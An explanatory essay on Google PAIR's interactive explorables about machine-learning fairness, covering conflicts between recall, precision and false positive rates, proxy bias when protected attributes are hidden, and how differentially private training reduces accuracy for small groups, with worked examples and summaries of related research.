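# Google PAIR's fairness explorables: Measuring Fairness, Hidden Bias and the piece on differential privacy

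## What the explorables are, and why fairness measures conflict

AI Explorables are short interactive web essays about machine learning, a kind of artificial intelligence in which programs learn patterns from data. Readers change the diagrams by dragging or with sliders, and the numbers on the page update. The essays come from People + AI Research (PAIR), a Google team that began in 2017 within the Google Brain research group. 9to5Google reported at the time that it had 12 full-time staff. By 2023 it was part of Google Research's Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology team, its co-leads wrote in *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Dixon and Terry, 2023). In June 2026, PAIR's home page still described a team that does research, builds open-source tools and publishes the explorables.

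Adam Pearce, a data visualization engineer at PAIR, launched the series on 7 May 2020 with a post on Google's blog, *Go hands-on with interactive AI visualizations*. Pearce wanted to reach people who have not studied AI and would struggle with papers full of formulas, but who still need to ask critical questions about it. The series opened with two essays on fairness: *Measuring Fairness*, about a model that diagnoses a disease, and *Hidden Bias*, about a model that predicts students' grades. The credits of *Measuring Fairness* give May 2020 and the launch post describes the essay, so the May 2021 date in a Hugging Face metadata file must be a mistake. *Measuring Diversity* followed in March 2021 and *Datasets Have Worldviews* in January 2022, and *Searching for Unintended Biases with Saliency* was out by May 2023. The metadata file gives no date for *Can a Model Be Differentially Private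 and Fair?*, which is about a side effect of privacy protection.

Pearce also promised a piece on how feedback loops affect a system's biases, but it seems never to have appeared. PAIR's index page, *Big ideas in machine learning, simply explained*, listed 15 essays in August 2026, none about feedback loops.

### A made-up disease

Google PAIR's *Measuring Fairness* opens with a drawing of imaginary patients, about half of them sick, and a model that screens them. Because the patients are imaginary, readers can see who is really sick and check the model's predictions. The model's errors are either false negatives, where it labels a sick person healthy, or false positives, where it labels a healthy person sick.

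Behind the picture, every patient has a score, and the model flags everyone whose score lies above a cut-off, the threshold. The reader's slider moves that threshold. Lowering it makes the model more aggressive, so that it catches more of the sick and also flags more of the healthy. Pearce tracks two numbers as this happens:

- **Recall** is the share of sick people whom the model flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged people who are sick.

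A clinic with a simple follow-up test can accept false alarms and aim for high recall, but precision matters more if the treatment uses a drug in short supply. Pearce mentions a third measure, **specificity**, only in a footnote. It is the share of healthy people whom the model does not flag, so one minus specificity is the false positive rate.

Then Pearce splits the crowd into children and adults. The disease has a higher base rate in children, meaning a larger share of them have it. The model catches the same percentage of sick people in both groups, but an adult who tests positive is less likely to be sick than a child who does. So Pearce gives each group its own slider. A stricter threshold for adults can equalize precision, the share of positive tests that are correct, but the model then misses more sick adults. No setting of the two sliders makes both measures equal across the groups.

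In an example with round numbers, 60 of 100 children and 40 of 100 adults are sick.

| | Sick people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 48 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 80% | 86% | 20% |
| Adults, same recall and specificity | 32 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 80% | 73% | 20% |
| Adults, stricter threshold | 24 of 40 | 4 of 60 | 60% | 86% | 7% |

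In the first two rows the test works equally well for both groups, in the sense that sick adults and sick children have the same chance of a correct result, as do healthy adults and healthy children. But there are more healthy adults than healthy children, and fewer sick adults than sick children, so false alarms make up 12 of the 44 positive results among adults and only 8 of the 56 among children. The stricter threshold removes 8 false alarms, but the model also misses 8 sick adults it caught before.

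A little algebra ties these numbers together. Write p for the base rate and imagine a group of N people. The model correctly flags recall × p × N of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision false ones; that is just what precision means. Multiply the two to get the number of false positives, then divide by the number of healthy people, (1 − p) × N. N cancels:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall

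For the children, the false positive rate is 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.8, or 20%, as in the table. Now suppose that adults are to have the same recall (80%) and precision (86%) as children. Only p / (1 − p) changes, dropping from 1.5 to 2/3, so the false positive rate falls to 8.9%. Adults can therefore match children on both measures only if the test is better for adults, wrongly flagging 8.9% of healthy adults compared with 20% of healthy children.

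### Is the conflict really inevitable?

The main text of *Measuring Fairness* is not quite consistent with its third footnote. In the main text, Pearce calls the clash between recall and precision inevitable "any time the base rates are different, and the test isn't perfect". In the footnote, he grants that someone with complete control over the rates of under- and over-diagnosis in both groups can equalize recall and precision across the groups, and that equality becomes impossible when a third measure, specificity, must also match.

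The footnote is closer to the truth. Each position of the threshold slider sets both recall and the false positive rate, so they can't be chosen separately. In the table, the score separates sick from healthy equally well in children and adults, so both groups have the same possible pairs of values. Equal recall therefore means equal false positive rates, and because the base rates differ, precision must differ too. The main text is correct in that case. If the score worked better on adults, the adult slider might well reach 80% recall at a false positive rate of 8.9%, and recall and precision would no longer conflict.

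A worse way to reach the same equality is to make the test less accurate for children. If it wrongly flags 18 of the 40 healthy children instead of 8, recall is still 80% in both groups and precision is now 73% in both. No adult is better off, and ten more healthy children get a false alarm. But someone who checked only recall and precision would record an improvement.

Adding specificity rules out both manoeuvres. If two groups share recall, precision and false positive rate, they must also share p, the only other quantity in the formula. The exception is when precision is 100%, because (1 − precision) is then zero and p drops out. Suppose a very cautious test flags 30 of the 60 sick children, 20 of the 40 sick adults, and nobody who is healthy. Recall is 50% in both groups, and precision and specificity are 100% in both, even though the base rates differ. The footnote gives equal base rates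 as the only exception, so it leaves out this case as well as the perfect test, which the main text does mention. The case is rare, since few useful tests produce no false alarms.

### Two theorems from 2016

Chouldechova had already derived the formula Pearce uses in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), to settle an argument about COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in US courts on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending regardless of the defendant's race.

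Chouldechova showed that both sides could be right. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The false positive rates were 45% and 23%, and recall was 72% and 52%. With those figures, the formula gives a precision of about 62% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. When base rates differ that much, a test with nearly equal precision cannot have equal error rates. Chouldechova states the result for precision strictly between 0 and 1, so it does not cover the cautious test that never raises a false alarm.

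In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, written at the same time, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) study probability scores before anyone applies a threshold. They set three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the children with a score of 0.7 are sick, and likewise for the adults. Sick people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should healthy people. They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the data allow perfect prediction or the base rates are equal. This limit applies however the score is produced, even if a panel of human judges assigns it.

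The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still applies to the cautious test. The test leaves 70 children unflagged, of whom 30 are sick (43%), and 80 adults unflagged, of whom 20 are sick (25%), so no single score for a negative result can be calibrated in both groups. Scoring the unflagged children 0.43 and the unflagged adults 0.25 restores calibration, but healthy children then have a higher average score than healthy adults. So Chouldechova's result is the one that matches what readers do with Pearce's sliders, but Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem is harder to avoid.

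Both had forerunners. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the incompatibility back to work on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s, and adds a result about checklists of fairness measures. Each measure of this kind compares an average across two groups. Even when base rates are equal, any finite number of these averages can match while the groups still differ in some way that none of them measures, so a model that passes every test on a list may fail a new one.

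They also set a lower limit on the conflict. The gap between the groups in the share of people flagged, plus the larger of the gaps in recall and in false positive rate, is always at least the base-rate gap times (recall − false positive rate). The difference in parentheses is a rough gauge of how informative the test is. The first two rows of the table meet this limit exactly. The model flags 56 children and 44 adults, a gap of 12 points; the base rates differ by 20 points, recall minus false positive rate is 60 points, and 0.2 × 0.6 is 0.12. With these base rates, a clinic could flag equal shares of children and adults and keep error rates equal only if the test's recall equaled its false positive rate, which would mean the test carried no information.

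### How equal is equal enough?

The main reply to the theorems is that nobody who runs a clinic or a bank asks for exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) asked what happens if a gap of a few percentage points counts as fair. They used a solver to list the combinations of recall, precision and false positive rate that two groups could have, in whole percentage points, for every pair of base rates. With no tolerance, 3,640 combinations counted as fair, all at equal base rates. With a tolerance of ten points, 199,314 did. With a tolerance of five points, many still did if the base rates differed by less than 20 points, and Bell and colleagues say that differences of 10 to 15 points are common in practice.

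Suppose a more accurate test keeps recall at 80% for both children and adults but wrongly flags only 6 healthy people in each group. The false positive rates are then 15% for children and 10% for adults, and precision is 89% and 84%. Every gap is within five points, even though the base rates are 20 points apart. With the original test, the gap in precision was 13 points. A better test can therefore bring the two groups close to equality on these measures, while moving the thresholds of a mediocre test may not.

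This is consistent with the approximate version of their theorem that Kleinberg and colleagues also proved. They showed that as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, the data must come ever closer to perfect prediction or equal base rates, but five points is a long way from zero. Whether it is small enough depends on the use. A five-point gap in false positive rates means 50 extra false alarms for every thousand healthy people, which is a nuisance if a false alarm leads to a blood test. The same gap would be much worse if a false alarm led to jail.

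The evidence from real data is weaker than it looks. Bell and colleagues took five datasets, including Ukrainian school exams, Taiwanese loans and Bangladeshi diabetes screening, and searched each for a list of people that would satisfy all three measures within tolerance without losing precision. For many outcomes they found such lists at every length they tried. For others they found few or none. On the Ukrainian-language exam, where the base rates were 4.3% for female and 10.7% for male students, no list worked, even though the gap was only 6.4 points. They had already found with their solver that low base rates leave less room than base rates near 50%. In the diabetes data, where 90% of women and 45% of men were sick, only very short lists worked. More important, the search used the true outcomes. It established that a fair selection exists, but a real model has to predict who is sick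 and may be unable to find it.

Later work mostly takes the optimistic side. *Embracing Contradiction*, a 2025 position paper, accepts the near-equality argument and holds that the impossibility results often overstate the trade-offs in practice. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) challenges the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people decide whether to obey a rule partly based on how the authorities will classify them, a well-chosen classifier can have equal error rates and equal precision across quite different groups. Chouldechova's formula still applies, so unless the classifier produces no false alarms, it must have made the base rates equal by changing what people do. That might help with tax evasion, where people choose whether to comply, but not with a disease.

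### Courtrooms, loans and the law

Pearce points readers to two other interactives. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt let readers set credit-score thresholds for a blue and an orange group. Giving loans to the same share of each group requires different thresholds from giving loans to the same share of the people in each group who would repay. Both groups repay at the same rate in this example, so the conflict comes from how the scores are distributed, not from base rates. Karen Hao and Jonathan Stray's courtroom game for MIT Technology Review, *Can you make AI fairer than a judge?* (2019), uses real COMPAS scores. To needlessly detain about 9% of both Black and white defendants, the player has to jail white defendants with a score of 7 and release Black defendants with the same score.

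In the medical example in *Measuring Fairness*, the reader knows who is sick, whereas the COMPAS data record only whether the police arrested a defendant again. Hao and Stray point out that Black defendants' higher rate of rearrest partly reflects a history of police targeting minorities. Equal error rates measured against such a skewed record are not worth much. Andrew Selbst, a law professor they interviewed, doubts the whole exercise because notions of fairness "lose their nuance" once someone turns them into mathematics. Pearce concedes much of this in the first footnote, acknowledging a gap between the essay's academic, mathematical standards and the social setting in which people use a model. In the second footnote, Pearce adds that equality may not even be the aim, since the model should probably be less aggressive with children if the treatment is riskier for them.

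Pearce advises choosing the fairness measure that suits the use, but a measure that requires separate thresholds for different groups may create legal problems. US law has two theories of discrimination that apply to protected attributes such as age, race and gender. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of such a trait, while disparate impact means applying a seemingly neutral rule that harms one group more than others. Setting a separate threshold for each race uses race explicitly, so it could be challenged as disparate treatment and, if the state does it, as a violation of the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection clause.

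The strength of the charge depends on what one thinks the law is for. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) sets out two principles. Under anti-classification, any differential treatment based on a protected attribute is discriminatory, which rules out separate thresholds. Under anti-subordination, the law should work to dismantle hierarchies between groups, and may take explicit account of race to do so. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) leans towards permitting separate thresholds. It argues that removing differential treatment should not itself count as disparate treatment, and that the two legal categories are less rigid than people often suppose.

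Banning separate thresholds might also achieve less than it seems to. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) proves that the best available trade-offs between a decision-maker's gains and a given fairness score always take the form of group-specific thresholds. Any flexible, high-performing model trained for such a trade-off will tend towards the same decisions, even if its inputs don't include a person's group.

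## Hidden Bias: what happens when a model is not told gender or income

In *Measuring Fairness*, the clinic knows which patients are children and can set a separate threshold for them. Google PAIR's *Hidden Bias* examines the opposite policy, where the model isn't given the protected attribute and so can't use it. The reader plays a college admissions officer predicting applicants' college grade point average (GPA) on a 4.0 scale.

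The simplest prediction is that students will do as well in college as they did in high school. This is too high more often than too low, because students usually get better grades in high school. A machine learning model would detect that pattern and lower its predictions, even without any information about how schools and colleges grade. Adding the application essay, clubs and zip code brings the predictions closer to the truth, and adding many more variables, including teacher recommendations, test scores, sports, interviews, race and gender, brings them closer still.

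Suppose that a sexist college culture used to lower women's grades. The culture has since improved, but the model learned from the old records and still predicts higher grades for men. Removing gender from the model's inputs may not help, because the model can construct a proxy for it from the remaining variables. The explorable highlights clubs, sports, interviews and portfolios as possible sources of such a proxy.

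The last example has a single input, the rating an alumni interviewer gives each applicant. The interviewer is quite accurate, but biased against applicants from low-income households. Household income makes no difference to college grades. Adding it as an input lets the model correct for the interviewer's bias, just as it corrected for generous high school grades, and makes its predictions fairer and more accurate.

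### Biased outcomes and biased inputs

The two examples lead to opposite advice because the bias enters in different places. The sexist culture distorted only the college grades that the model learns to predict, whereas the interviewer distorted only one of the model's inputs.

Suppose that among past students with a certain school record, men averaged 3.0 in college and women 2.7, and that bias caused the entire difference. Developers commonly fit models that predict grades by minimizing the average squared error, and the prediction that does this is the mean. A model given gender therefore predicts 2.7 for a woman with this record. If the model isn't given her gender, but her clubs and sports imply a 90% chance that she is a woman, it predicts the mean for students like her, which is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 2.73. Leaving out gender reduces her penalty from 0.3 points to 0.27. This calculation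 assumes that there is plenty of data and that clubs and sports carry no information about grades except through gender.

Hiding gender still reduces the bias. Suppose half the students are women, and each student has either a profile shared by 90% women or one shared by 90% men. One woman in ten then has the mostly male profile and gets a prediction of 2.97, while one man in ten has the mostly female profile and gets 2.73. The average gap between women and men shrinks from 0.3 to about 0.19, so a proxy that is right nine times out of ten preserves a little under two-thirds of the bias.

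For the biased input, suppose the interviewer overrates high-income applicants by 0.4 points. Two applicants will both earn 3.0, but the interviewer rates the richer one 3.4 and the poorer one 3.0. A model given income data subtracts 0.4 from the first rating and predicts 3.0 for both. Another model can subtract only one constant from every rating. If the two income groups are equally large, the best constant is 0.2, so this model predicts 3.2 and 2.8. If three-quarters of applicants had high incomes, the best constant would be 0.3, and the poorer applicant's prediction would fall to 2.7.

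The table compares two students who will both earn a 3.0 under today's fairer conditions. In the last column, each student has the typical profile for their group.

| | Model told the attribute | Attribute hidden, no proxies | Attribute hidden, 90% proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased outcomes: woman / man | 2.70 / 3.00 | 2.85 / 2.85 | 2.73 / 2.97 |
| Biased input: high income / low income | 3.00 / 3.00 | 3.20 / 2.80 | 3.04 / 2.96 |

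When the outcomes are biased, hiding gender from the model closes the gap, but proxies reopen most of it. When an input is biased, hiding income creates a gap because the model can't correct for the interviewer's bias. A proxy such as zip code closes most of that gap by revealing the applicant's income. This income case is the example in *Hidden Bias* where hiding a trait does harm. Pearce blurred this a little when launching the series by saying that hiding gender can in some cases increase bias, which is possible but isn't what the example shows.

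In one case, women earned grades 0.3 points lower than men with the same school record. In the other, high-income students earned grades 0.4 points lower than low-income students with the same rating. A model cannot tell these cases apart and will reproduce both differences if it can. Someone has to know from outside the data that the women's grades were unfair and the high-income students' grades were not.

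### How the simulation works

*Hidden Bias* states that its data are simulated, and the code Google (2020) released for it also contains no trained model. The code draws a random college grade for each of 150 invented students and removes those whose values fall outside the chart. To make a "prediction", it takes the high school grade, subtracts the usual drop in college, and moves the result part of the way towards the true college grade. It then adds a random amount of up to 0.6 points for a man or subtracts a random amount of up to 0.6 for a woman.

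When the reader crosses out gender, the code keeps this gap and moves each dot by at most an eighth of a point. The chart illustrates what would happen if an algorithm found an almost perfect proxy for gender among the clubs and sports, though no algorithm has found one.

The income example also overstates how much the extra information helps, but for a different reason. The code raises each high-income applicant's rating by a random amount of up to half a point and lowers each low-income applicant's rating by a random amount in the same range. When the reader adds income, the chart removes each applicant's exact bias, but a real model that knew income could remove only the average bias of each group. Before the code drops any students, the typical error (the root mean square) without income is about 0.33 points. Subtracting group averages would reduce it to 0.21, but the chart shows 0.15.

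None of this makes the explorable wrong. Its simulation shows that the effect is possible, as the arithmetic above does without any code. But it can't show how often the effect occurs in practice or how large it is, because the programmer chose both.

### Proxies in language models

Later research supports the claim that a model can infer a trait it was not given. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on résumés without names. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 100 résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore, then made 40 variants of each. The variants kept the same qualifications and work experience and differed only in a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, which hinted that the candidate was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman.

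The models were very good at inferring ethnicity and gender from indirect cues. On F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, they reached between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. They inferred ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies and activities. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 for ethnicity with the full section and about the same without the hobbies, volunteering and activities, but only 0.130 when the languages were also removed.

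Even when qualifications were equal, the models tended to favour résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men, both when comparing two résumés and when scoring a whole pool for a shortlist. Asking a model to explain its decision could widen the gaps.

Recognition was near-perfect partly because Tan and colleagues deliberately used common stereotypes, such as mosque volunteering for Malay candidates and baking pastries for women. Gender and ethnicity will be harder to infer from many real résumés. The models may also have favored candidates for speaking Mandarin rather than for their ethnicity, even though the researchers had excluded advertisements that required a particular language.

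*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) offers more direct evidence of the cause. The researchers signalled race through an alumni network at either a historically Black institution (Howard University or Morehouse College) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). They acknowledge that a college also signals prestige, region and academic focus. But they used separate synthetic data to locate the patterns that represent race inside the models, and suppressing those patterns significantly reduced the bias. If prestige alone had caused the bias, suppressing them should have had little effect.

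Unlike *Hidden Bias*, both experiments used models that weren't trained on an employer's past decisions, so the results don't measure how much of an old grading bias a college's own model would pass on. They do strongly suggest that deleting a name or gender field isn't enough to prevent bias.

### Race and predicted college grades

There is also evidence from real students for the other claim, that including a protected attribute can make predictions fairer. In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan used a US government survey that followed a nationally representative sample of eighth-graders from 1988 to 2000. They took 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college, and used their high school records and test scores to predict who would have a college GPA below 2.75.

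They then simulated a college that admits half the applicants, choosing from a model's separate rankings of Black and white applicants. They compared three models at the point where 14% of the admitted class would have a GPA below 2.75. Black students made up 7% of the class using a model without race as an input, and 19% using a model with it. They made up 11% using a third model, for which the researchers had adjusted the high school variables so that both groups had the same averages.

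The race-blind model did worse because high school results, such as test scores, predicted college success differently for Black and white students. It had to apply one rule to everyone, and nine in ten of the students were white. It placed some Black applicants in the second-riskiest tenth, while the race-aware model correctly placed them in the safest tenth.

The gain must come from predictors that relate to the outcome differently in the two groups, a difference a model can learn only if it knows each applicant's group. This differs somewhat from the case of the biased interviewer. With separate lists, a bias that lowered every Black applicant's score by the same amount would do no harm, because the order within each list would stay the same.

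The direction of the gain is more convincing than its size. Half of the 4,743 students is about 2,370, and 19% of that is 450, which is nearly every Black student in the sample. When a college admits almost all of them, ranking them more accurately can hardly change who gets in. Survey weights may explain some of this, but the jump from 7% to 19% is an unreliable guide to what a real college could expect. The result also treats college grades as accurate, but if professors marked Black students down, a model given race would learn that bias too.

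### Objections to using the attribute

A US college could not adopt this admissions system today, because it uses separate lists by race and the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in *SFFA v. Harvard* in 2023. The question is subtler when a college uses race only to improve the predictions and keeps a single list for everyone. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, is about whether developers who take race into account to prevent bias against Black people thereby discriminate against white people. Some scholars assume that they do and defend the practice as a form of affirmative action, but the article challenges that assumption.

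*Hidden Bias* mostly avoids the problem by using household income, which US federal discrimination law does not generally cover. Still, applicants may distrust a college that asks for their income and promises to use it in their favour. They would have some reason to, since in the first example a model that is given gender uses it against women.

Adding an attribute such as gender to the model does not correct bias in the outcomes it learns from. The college needs to train it on less biased outcomes, such as grades awarded after the culture improved. Google PAIR says that correcting for bias is not always easy, "especially in circumstances like the historically toxic college culture where unbiased data is limited".

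Real colleges face a similar problem. Gándara and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, found that models of student success are less accurate for racially minoritized students, and that common methods of reducing bias generally fail to eliminate the disparities. The American Educational Research Association's summary, *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*, warned that an admissions model might reject minority applicants because earlier students of the same race had done less well. This is the first example in *Hidden Bias* with race in place of gender. Lower accuracy doesn't prove that this is happening, though, because a model can be inaccurate about a group without systematically underrating it. There is also no record of the grades those earlier students would have earned in a fairer college.

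### Three related explorables

Google PAIR's *Measuring Diversity* is about choosing a varied set of search results. Readers pick shapes, aiming for about 30% green and 35% with dots. If no selection meets every target, they can minimize either the average difference from the targets or the largest difference, and the two rules produce different selections. Neither rule accounts for which traits matter, so two sets of pictures of doctors, one varied in shirt colour and the other in gender, can get identical scores.

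Google PAIR's *What Have Language Models Learned?* (July 2021) lets readers give sentences with a missing word to BERT, an early language model trained to guess hidden words. BERT fills in more typically masculine jobs for people named Jim than for people named Jane. Zari, a version of BERT with extra training on sentences with the gendered nouns swapped, is equally likely to call a doctor "he" or "she". But its developers did not swap names, so first names still act as a proxy for gender, and Zari links masculine names with doctors almost as strongly as BERT does.

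Google PAIR's *Datasets Have Worldviews* is about how groups are defined. A model sorts shapes into shaded and unshaded, and the reader checks whether it makes more mistakes on circles, triangles or rectangles. Some shapes are lumpy blobs, so the reader must decide whether labellers should put them in the nearest category or call them "other". The model makes the same mistakes either way, but the instructions to the labellers change which group it seems to do worst on.

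## Privacy protection and accuracy for small groups

Unlike *Hidden Bias*, Google PAIR's *Can a Model Be Differentially Private and Fair?* (January 2022) uses trained models. It examines how protecting privacy, by making a model reveal less about the people in its training data, can also make the model less accurate for small groups.

Pearce begins with two small models that separate red dots from blue ones. Their training data differ only in one isolated dot in the upper left, which is red in one dataset and blue in the other. The models' boundary lines look very different near that dot, so anyone with access to the model may be able to infer the dot's colour. That would be serious if the colour represented how someone voted. People have also extracted credit card numbers from larger language models and reconstructed faces from larger image models.

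Models like these learn by gradient descent, a long series of small steps. At each step, every training example contributes a gradient, an arrow showing how the model should change to reduce its error on that example. In private training, the developer shortens any arrow longer than a set cap, which is called gradient clipping, and then adds random noise to the total. This method is called differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. As the reader turns up the noise, the boundary lines that the red dot could have produced overlap more with those the blue dot could have produced, which gives the dot's owner plausible deniability.

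### What the guarantee permits

Let M be a training procedure, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here e is about 2.718. A smaller ε means stricter privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure, which researchers usually set below one divided by the number of training examples.

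With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a result that has a 10% chance under one version of a person's data can have at most a 27% chance under another. An attacker who initially thinks red and blue are equally likely can become at most 73% sure after seeing the model. At ε = 8, the same calculation allows 99.97%, which sounds like no protection. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a more reassuring figure for DP-SGD. At ε = 8, an attacker who has narrowed the search to 18 equally likely people can't identify the right one with more than 50% probability. The paper gives 1 to 10 as the typical range of ε in practice.

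### Why small groups lose more

Suppose one training step uses 95 majority examples with gradients of size 0.5 and 5 minority examples with gradients of size 4, and that all the gradients within each group point in the same direction. Minority gradients are often larger because the model has learned less about the minority.

| | Majority total | Minority total | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
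| No clipping | 47.5 | 20 | 30% |
| Sizes capped at 1 | 47.5 | 5 | 9.5% |

The noise does further damage. It has to be large enough to hide any one person's contribution, so its size is proportional to the cap. One experiment in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) used noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 times the cap. If the two groups pull at right angles to each other, the majority's pull is 59 times as large as that noise, but the minority's is only 6 times as large.

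Raising the cap to 4 restores the minority's pull to 20, but it also increases the noise to 3.2, so the minority's ratio of pull to noise stays at 6. The majority's ratio drops from 59 to 15, which gives a developer who tunes the cap for overall accuracy a good reason to keep it low.

Noise has a similar effect on plain statistics. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives √2/(εn) as the typical error that noise adds to a percentage estimated from n people. At ε = 1, this is 0.014 percentage points for a group of 10,000 and 1.4 points for a group of 100. The error from noise is thus a hundred times larger in the smaller group, while ordinary sampling error is only ten times larger.

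Google PAIR mentions the 2020 US census for this reason. It was the first US census to use differential privacy, and its counts affect how states draw congressional districts. Pujol and colleagues (2020) found that privacy noise in census data could lead to worse allocation decisions for some groups. But Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) later pointed out in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* that those experiments used ε values around 0.00001. By the formula above, noise at that level would typically shift a single count by more than 100,000 people, so the result is a poor guide to the harm from ordinary privacy levels.

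### Handwritten digits

The explorable's main experiments use MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Pearce takes a ranking of the digits from an earlier paper. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* trained a series of increasingly private models and recorded the strictest privacy level at which each digit was still labelled correctly. Models trained with strict privacy still labelled typical digits correctly. The first digits they got wrong included "3"s that look more like a 2 or a 9. Forgetting such examples can even help if they are mislabelled.

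More data eases the conflict between privacy and accuracy. A model trained on 7,500 examples reaches 90% accuracy only with extremely weak privacy, while one trained on 60,000 reaches it with stricter privacy than almost any real deployment uses. Accuracy also varies between digits and between groups within a digit. Recognising an 8 takes more data or weaker privacy than recognising a 0. Left-slanting 1s are no harder to recognise than other 1s, but the training data contain few of them, so a private model can do well on 1s overall and badly on the left-slanting ones.

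The appendix tests this with models that tell 1s from 7s, where digits rotated by 90° stand in for the small group. A model trained without rotated digits does no better on them than random guessing. When 5% of the training digits are rotated, a few models succeed, all with plenty of data and weak privacy. At 10% or 20%, a model can handle both kinds of digit under stricter privacy with the same amount of data. Pearce attributes this to the diminishing returns of extra data. Stricter privacy works like having less data, which reduces accuracy only slightly on upright digits, where the model has examples to spare, but a lot on rotated digits, which it has only begun to learn.

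Rebalancing the existing data doesn't avoid the problem. In the clipping example, a developer would have to use each of the five minority examples 19 times to match the 95 majority examples. One person's maximum pull on the model would then rise from 1 to 19, so the developer would need 19 times as much noise or have to accept a much weaker privacy guarantee for those five people. Discarding 90 majority examples instead would reduce the majority's pull from 47.5 to 2.5 but wouldn't strengthen the minority's.

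Adding five people from the minority, by contrast, would double the group's influence without anyone's contribution exceeding the cap. This is why Google PAIR recommends collecting more data from underrepresented groups. The advice is sound but not always practical. A hospital can't simply recruit more patients with a rare disease, and people in small groups may have good reasons not to share more data. Weakening the privacy protection instead would put the same people at risk, because a model is most likely to expose the unusual examples in its training data.

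### Tests on images, text and patients

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov provide the main evidence that the problem extends beyond slanted digits, and the clearest test of its cause. They cut the number of 8s in MNIST from 5,851 to 500 and trained models with clipping, noise, both (as in DP-SGD) or neither. Accuracy on 8s was 97% with neither, 93% with either one alone, and 77% with both (ε = 6.23). Accuracy on 2s, which were still plentiful, fell only from 99% to 98%. After 60 passes through the data, the average gradient for 8s still had a size of 110, far above the clipping limit of 1.

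They found similar patterns elsewhere:

- **Faces.** They trained a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces. Private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces.
- **Tweets.** A model judged whether tweets were positive or negative, using 60,000 in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Accuracy fell much more on the latter.
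- **Species.** With eight classes of plants and animals, ranging from 20,574 images of birds to 1,119 of ray-finned fish, the private model almost matched the ordinary one on large classes and did worse on the smaller ones. Reptiles were an exception, with few images but good accuracy.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov created some of the imbalances themselves. The private tweet model also learned so slowly that they added an emoji indicating both sentiment and dialect to 90% of the tweets.

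Group size doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy either. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports a case in which private training reduced accuracy more for men than for women, even though the ordinary model was less accurate for women.

The explorable's medical example comes from *Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020), which used records of 21,877 intensive-care stays and 112,120 chest X-rays. The paper measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. With strict privacy, AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.60 for a simple model predicting deaths, and from 0.84 to 0.49 for the X-ray model.

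Standard measures of fairness between groups hardly changed, probably because the private models performed so poorly for everyone. So Suriyakumar and colleagues also estimated how much each group's training data helped or harmed predictions for other patients. Black patients' data were the most helpful for predicting deaths among Black patients when models were trained without privacy, but white patients' data became the most helpful under strict privacy.

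For predictions about Black patients, differential privacy reduced the average influence of Black patients' data from 0.44 to 0.12, where positive numbers mean helpful. The average for white patients' data fell further, from 0.48 to −0.40, so on average it did harm. Its standard deviation rose from 1.39 to 4.10, which means white patients' data came to matter more in both directions. Google PAIR's summary that Black patients' data had less influence and white patients' data had more therefore needs qualifying, because the increase for white patients' data was in the spread, not the average. These figures are only for the simple model of deaths, because the method for measuring influence doesn't work for neural networks.

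### What the proofs rule out

All of these are measurements of particular models. Other researchers have asked whether any learning method could be private, fair and accurate at once. Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, argued that in some cases differential privacy rules out exactly equal false positive and false negative rates, even for a learner that knows the whole population. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in their proof, because the classifier they had constructed to be unfair is actually fair. Agarwal then proved a stronger result that also covers approximate fairness.

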